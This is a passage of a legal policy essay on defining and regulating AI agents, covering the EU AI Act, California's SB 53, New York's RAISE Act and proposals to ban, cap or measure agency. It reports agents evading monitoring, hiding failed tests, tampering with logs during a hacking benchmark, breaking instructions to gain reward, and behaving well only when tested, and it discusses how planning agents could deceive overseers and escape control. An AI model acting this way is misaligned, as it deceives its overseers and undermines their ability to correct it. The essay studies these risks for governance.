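Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents are AI systems but think the Act fits them badly. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a distinct role. Agents make all three assumptions less reliable. A model's provider can't foresee every set of tools that others will connect to the model, and the company that chooses the tools may know little about how the model behaves.

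Their main example is a vending business that Anthropic's model Claude ran in the company's office. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to demand, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. A later version did much better in the same office, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

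If an agent like this were high-risk, Article 15 would require appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance. Accuracy is easy to define for a program that recognises faces, because someone can check each answer, but there is no comparable list of correct answers for running a shop. Profit is an imperfect measure, because an agent could raise it by deceiving customers. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act relies on accuracy, robustness and consistency as substitutes, without requiring an agent to perform its task in ways people would accept. They think robustness comes closest to what is needed.

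The criticism of Article 15 is convincing, but the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, and these could include a tendency to deceive customers. A more basic problem with the example is that running a vending machine isn't a high-risk use, so none of these requirements would apply.

Osmond and Jego go further, claiming that the division between provider and deployer no longer holds for agents. In their example, a company takes an open model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The Act can handle this case better than they suggest, because a company that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name is that system's provider. Responsibility is harder to assign when agents from several companies interact and no company built the combination.

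### Official definitions of an AI agent

The EU's AI Act now mentions agentic AI without defining it. The 2026 amendments added Annex XIV, a list of codes that identify which kinds of AI an assessment body is competent to check. One code covers emerging technologies that have no code of their own, "including Agentic AI". The code does not affect which duties apply. An assessment body that wants to use it will have to decide, alone or with its national authority, how to distinguish agentic AI from ordinary generative AI.

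Osmond and Jego surveyed eleven frameworks, some of them official, and found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI as of March 2026. The framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and the OECD's Recommendation both treat agents as ordinary AI systems. However, a separate OECD paper from February 2026 compares features of agentic AI with the OECD's definition of an AI system.

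Data protection authorities have written looser descriptions. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office describes agentic AI as something that "integrates large language models with other tools" and can plan, reason, act and learn. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, reserves the term for systems that coordinate several agents. Osmond and Jego object that one agent with the right tools is already agentic. They are right that the number of agents is a poor guide to risk, since a single agent can delete a database.

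Their own definition has a different fault. It describes a system that pursues defined goals through multi-step actions while "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, this would exclude an agent that bypassed its guardrails, just when a regulator would most want the law to cover it. The phrase "human-defined objectives" in the American statute has the same problem. They also argue that an agent's instructions and tools strictly limit its purpose, so if it can access data it doesn't need, the developer has failed to restrict it. Restricting access is good advice, but agents in several experiments read their instructions and then broke them, so instructions and permissions need separate treatment.

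The US federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 defines a related term, "electronic agent", as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to a record "without review or action by an individual at the time". The definition exists so that a contract is still valid when no person checked it. It requires only that the software can act without supervision and doesn't mention goals or planning, so it would cover a simple online shop that confirms orders automatically as well as an agent that negotiates prices. This breadth is useful in contract law because a buyer needs to know that an order is valid however the seller's software works.

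### The American triggers

The federal order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, combined its test of evading human control with a threshold of computing power. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model and the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set more detailed criteria, this duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Two states later adopted versions of both the test and the threshold.

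California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines an AI model in much the same words as the OECD definition, including varying autonomy and explicit or implicit objectives. Those words do little to narrow the law. Its duties apply to developers of "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight.

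The law's definition of catastrophic risk depends partly on how a model behaves. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It can arise from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It can also arise when a model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it. This second test uses autonomy more sensibly than the definition of an AI system does, because lack of oversight counts only when the conduct is also dangerous.

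SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. One kind is a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception is evidence of a propensity, and no authority has to establish the model's ultimate goal. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, so the reporting requirement doesn't discourage developers from running such tests.

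That last condition excludes most of the misconduct that researchers have found in ordinary use. Some of the coding agents in Zhang's study tried to evade monitoring, but an agent that hides a failed test from its user is very unlikely to threaten 50 lives. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are a closer case. They tried to tamper with logs during a benchmark of hacking skills that wasn't designed to provoke deception. The state could probably insist on a report only if the episode showed that the model had become more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge that.

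New York's RAISE Act had a broader trigger when legislators passed it in June 2025. Its list of possible safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". On its own, this phrase would cover a coding agent that installs a missing library without asking, so the bill also required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it close to California's law, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

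Evading control and deceiving a developer are closer to alignment risk than anything in the legal definitions of AI. Both American tests are based on whether a model's behavior shows resistance to correction, so they would apply equally to a model that had learned a wrong goal and to one that was pursuing its user's goal too single-mindedly. However, thresholds limit what the tests cover. A developer whose model was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations has no duties under SB 53, however often the model deceives people, and a model that causes $10 million of damage at each of a hundred companies may never cause the single billion-dollar incident that the law describes.

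## Proposals to regulate agency directly

Current rules for advanced models and agents rely mostly on intended purpose, computing power and capability. Several groups of researchers propose regulating agency itself, either by prohibiting the strongest agents or by limiting how agentic a system may be. They disagree about what agency is and how to measure it, and some legal scholars think the law does not need to settle these questions.

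### Prohibiting some agents

The strictest proposal comes from Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook behind the legal definitions. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* covers *long-term planning agents*, which choose plans by how well they expect each one to serve a goal over a long period. Suppose people reward such an agent only when they approve of its work. A capable enough agent could collect more reward by stopping those people from withholding it, so it has an incentive to deceive them and escape their control. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have this incentive, not only those that learn from rewards.

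A regulator would normally test a product for such tendencies, but Cohen and colleagues think tests are unlikely to reveal them in a sufficiently capable agent. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), a position paper that proposes basing regulation on how autonomously agents operate, describes several ways a test could fail. An agent might recognise the test and behave well, wait to misbehave until a date when customers are already using it, or misbehave only when its supervisors aren't paying attention.

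Cohen and colleagues therefore propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. Regulators would then not have to determine a finished agent's goals. But a statute would have to define "sufficiently capable" and "long-term". If it covered only plans longer than a day, a developer could stop its agent after 23 hours and pass its notes to a new copy. The rule could also miss agents with modest goals, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were only pursuing a high benchmark score.

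*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sets a different threshold. It defines a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", and it ranks systems on five levels by how much of a program's flow the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | nothing, as the program only displays the model's output |
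| Router | which of several prepared paths the program follows |
| Tool call | which function the program runs, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | whether the program continues, and what it does next |
| Fully autonomous agent | new code, which the model writes and the program runs |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. Inaccuracy is a nuisance in a simple processor but more serious in an agent, because one mistake leads to the next. Benthall and Clark (2025) calculate in *Validity Is What You Need* that an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes four steps correctly only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Control also matters for security, because an attacker who tricks an agent into sending out confidential files can use them to damage the user's reputation and pick further victims. Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomous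 agents are also more helpful, but consider semi-autonomous systems a better balance of risk and benefit.

The paper makes an ethical case to developers rather than drafting a law. A legislator who wanted to turn it into law would find that its definition of full autonomy doesn't match its scale. Ordinary coding agents routinely write and run code, which puts them at the top of the scale. Yet a coding agent in a sealed test environment stays within constraints that people set, so it isn't fully autonomous by the definition. If it escapes, it becomes fully autonomous, but by then a ban is too late. The scale also captures little about persuasion, since an adviser that gradually steers a client's pension into the wrong fund could be rated a simple processor.

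### Measuring agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph would let companies build agents but limit their agency, which they divide into three dimensions:

- **Preference rigidity:** how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding, whatever the task requires.
- **Independent operation:** how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking people.
- **Goal persistence:** how steadily it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

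They propose to read these from the model's activations. The idea extends an earlier experiment in which researchers trained probes to detect what a language model had inferred about its user, such as age and education, and then changed those inferences by altering the activations. For agency, each dimension would have one probe that gives a reading and another that supplies a direction, v, in which to push the activations, h:

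h ← h + α × v

An operator chooses a target between −1 and 1, and software adjusts α until the reading matches the target. For example, if an agent's reading for independent operation is 0.7 and the operator sets the "agency slider" to 0.2, the software pushes the activations away from independence until the reading falls to 0.2. This should make the agent ask more questions.

Boddy and Joseph suggest four legal uses for the readings. Regulators could require tests before release to check that an agent stays within its limits even under adversarial conditions. They could also set different limits for different sectors. An agent in critical infrastructure, for example, might need low rigidity and independence but high persistence. Insurers could charge more for high-agency systems in sensitive work. Governments could set a hard cap on agency, much as they limit emissions, and prohibit the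 development or deployment of any system above it.

Boddy and Joseph propose this method but do not test it, and they say it still "requires empirical validation". A model may not represent agency as simply as it represents a guess about someone's age, and it may not use the information that a probe detects.

The sliders' units are another difficulty. A push of size 1 shifts the probe's reading by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the readings vary across a set of calibration tasks. Boddy and Joseph expect this to give the sliders the same meaning in every model. But the same push could greatly change a model whose independence varies widely between tasks and barely affect one whose independence hardly varies.

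Agents that score lower on measures of agency may not always be safer. Capping persistence or goal-directedness could produce agents that forget their safety instructions, and capping rigidity could make an agent easier to persuade to break a rule.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), describe agents by a profile of four properties: autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. A self-driving taxi, for instance, works without help and can injure people, but it does only one job. A chatbot can discuss almost anything but changes little by itself. Including efficacy is an advantage over Boddy and Joseph's dimensions, because the damage an agent can do depends heavily on what it can affect. However, a legislator cannot derive legal duties from a profile until someone decides which combinations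 are too dangerous.

### Judging conduct without finding a goal

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that the law should avoid asking whether an AI system has intentions. In areas such as free speech, copyright and criminal law, liability often depends on what someone intended. An American official who sues for libel, for example, has to show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a chatbot invents the statement, there may be nobody with the required state of mind. Current AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do, so companies could escape liability by using a program to do something for which an employee would be liable.

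Ayres and Balkin propose applying objective standards, which the law already uses in many places, and holding the people and companies behind the program responsible. In copyright, a court would ask whether the company had made sufficient efforts to reduce the risk of infringement, and wouldn't have to examine every output that resembles a protected work. If the efforts were sufficient, Ayres and Balkin would treat the company's practices as fair use.

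Under negligence law, a court can judge conduct without identifying a goal behind it. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a person is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a coding agent has a 1 in 500 chance each year of deleting records worth $1 million, an expected loss of $2,000. If backups would have prevented that loss for $300 a year, a company without them is negligent, whether the agent deleted the records to free up space, to hide a mistake or for no reason.

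This is the most practical of the proposals for everyday harm, but it doesn't remove the need to study how agents behave. The 1 in 500 in the calculation has to be estimated, and a developer that knows its model tends to cheat has to take more care than one with good reason to think otherwise. Measurements of propensity are therefore evidence of how much care the company should have taken. Liability is also a weak deterrent against a catastrophe whose costs no company could pay, which is the case Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

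### Limiting capability instead

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting how capable AI becomes, whatever goals it has. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends *perplexity* as a measure that developers could share. It shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that in fact came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. One that gives it 1/2 half the time and 1/8 the other half has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, the *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

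Pachocki suggests that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as a way to keep superintelligence from becoming too capable relative to people. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

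Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight and calls loss an excellent research tool, but argues that it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

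OpenAI's figures support the first point. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also had similar scores. Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because the companies divide text into pieces differently and train on different data.

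Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate the gaming problem with the letter Z, which a model could do without and still be extremely capable. If a model has an average loss of 1.5 (a perplexity of about 4.5) and its developer makes it predict 1% of the text badly, with a loss of 20 there, the average rises to 0.99 × 1.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.685 (a perplexity of about 5.4). The model then looks considerably weaker, although it predicts the other 99% as well as before.

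For alignment, Kaplan's most worrying objection is that a cap on perplexity alone could push developers towards reinforcement learning. Pretraining produces a predictor, while reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results, and in several experiments agents trained this way have learned to break rules to get the reward. The cap could therefore lead developers to build models that are weaker predictors but are trained harder to pursue goals.

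The cap might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at their frontier. If the same held elsewhere, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. Larsen and colleagues consider a perplexity limit good but weaker than other ways of slowing development, and would use it only alongside other measures.

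Laws that rely on training compute have a related problem. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that they assume greater capability comes from larger-scale pretraining, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. Pretraining has improved again since then, and by Mowshowitz's account this began at OpenAI with GPT-5.3. A fixed rule about one stage of training can therefore become less useful and then more useful again within a couple of years.

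### What a legal measure of agency would need

A measure used to decide whether a company may sell a product has to meet stricter standards than one researchers use to compare models. An authority must be able to observe what is being measured, and the measure must be hard for companies to game. The result should stay stable when the setting changes, and the test should be cheap enough to repeat for every product and update.

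In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set similar requirements for a rule that would limit the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. Their definition has to work even if companies relabel or rearrange their activities to escape it, and reasonable experts should largely agree on how to apply it. They note that counting everything an AI company does would meet these requirements, but they want to leave room for safety research. The equivalent for agency would be to regulate every AI system, which would be simple but would put a spam filter under the same limits as a coding agent.

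The table applies the four standards to the main candidates. Nobody has tested them side by side, so the entries are judgements.

| Measure | Observable | Hard to game | Stable across settings | Cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | yes, from the developer's records | partly | yes | yes |
| Perplexity | yes, with access to the pretrained model | no | yes for one model, but hard to compare between companies | yes |
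| Agency probes | only with access to activations | unknown | unknown | perhaps, once somebody has built them |
| Levels based on program code | yes, with access to the code | partly | no | fairly |

Training compute and perplexity do best on stability and cost, but neither of them measures agency.

Boddy and Joseph argue that probes are harder to deceive than tests of a model's output, because an agent that manipulates its answers may be unable to manipulate its activations. Even if that is true, a developer that knows which probe the regulator uses could train the model until the probe's reading falls, without checking whether the model's behaviour changed. Keeping the probe secret would prevent this, but then the developer couldn't use it to control its own product.

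A developer could evade levels based on code in a different way, by moving the part that runs new code into a separate service so that the main program appears to make only ordinary tool calls. An inspector who knew about the separate service and examined both parts together would notice this.

### One coding agent, four scores

Stability is the hardest of the four standards to meet. Suppose a regulator measures independent operation by giving a coding agent 100 repair jobs with unclear instructions and counting how many it finishes without asking a question. The legal limit is 50. The regulator tests one model with two prompts and two sets of tools, and gets these (invented) results:

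| Prompt | File editor only | File editor and command line |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask whenever you are unsure" | 25 | 40 |
| "Finish without interrupting me" | 60 | 85 |

The prompt matters, and so do the tools, because an agent without a command line can't run the tests itself and has to ask the user to. The model's weights are the same in all four cells, but the agent is legal in two and illegal in the other two. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, the prompt makes no difference, but adding the command line moves the agent to the top level because the agent can then run the code it writes.

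The regulator has to decide which score counts. If it tests the default settings, the developer will ship the agent with the cautious prompt and the file editor, and a customer can undo both in a minute. If it uses the highest score from any setting, someone can write a pushier prompt or add another tool to raise the score. Most capable models would then exceed the limit, and the test would mainly measure capability. The regulator could instead test each product as sold and make anyone who changes the prompt or tools responsible for the new score. This suits a product with locked settings, but it is harder to apply to a coding agent, because users give it new instructions with every job.

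Testing an AI system in more settings helps but costs more. For example, three prompts, four sets of tools and two levels of access make 24 combinations. At 100 jobs per combination and $5 a job, one round of tests costs $12,000, and repeating it for monthly updates costs $144,000 a year. A large developer could afford that, but a small firm that adapts someone else's model probably couldn't. Even then, the tests may not predict what happens in other settings, as was the case with Anthropic's vending agent at the *Wall Street Journal*.

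Benthall and Clark conclude that general tests of a model can't show whether an agent will work properly for a particular business. They want the people who rely on an agent to validate the whole application in its own setting, and to keep checking it because the supplier may change the underlying model. Both work for a company that sells AI governance services, so they have an interest in this conclusion. A regulator could take the same approach without calculating an agency score. For example, a rule that no agent may delete records from a live database without a person's approval would apply to all four versions of the coding agent, and an inspector could test each version by trying to get it to break the rule.

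### Inferring intent from indirect evidence

Supporters of a legal test for agency can reply that these standards are too strict, because courts already decide vague questions that cannot be settled by measurement. Courts rule on intent, for example, even though nobody can observe a defendant's mind and two juries might disagree. If a man insures a warehouse for three times its value, empties it and is seen buying petrol the night before it burns down, a jury may conclude that he meant to burn it.

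In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to AI. They draw on experiments in which agents kept pursuing goals and developed their own strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a specific purpose. They try this approach on recent lawsuits, including claims that a chatbot provider was responsible for people's deaths. The law firm Jones Walker explains that they separate attributing intent to an AI from recognizing it as a legal person, so its conduct can count against a developer or user without giving the system any rights.

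The reply also weakens the objection that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference. A court can ask whether particular conduct was intentional under a particular rule, and the rule determines whose conduct and which outcomes matter, so the court doesn't need a frame that suits every purpose.

Courts would even have evidence about AI that they can't get about people, because an AI agent's situation can be replayed. Suppose a coding agent deleted a test, and its developer says this was an accident. If the developer kept the exact version of the model and its full input, an expert could replay the original situation 100 times, then another 100 times with the test changed so that the agent's code would pass it. If the agent deleted the test in 60 of the original runs and 3 of the changed ones, it would be hard to argue that the deletion had nothing to do with hiding a failure. The expert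 would still have to consider whether the agent recognised that it was being evaluated.

Ayres and Balkin could argue that a court doesn't need findings about intent if it can ask whether the developer took reasonable care. That is probably right for most damages claims. Findings about intent would be more useful where a rule already depends on purpose, as the EU's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques does.

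The comparison with courts is much less useful for proposals to limit or cap agency. A jury considers one act after it has happened, with evidence about the circumstances. An authority that enforces a ceiling on agency has to decide before release, when the agent hasn't done anything yet and customers have still to use it with their own prompts and tools. Criminal law doesn't attempt this with people either. It punishes a man for burning down his warehouse, but it doesn't limit how determined people may be in pursuing their goals.
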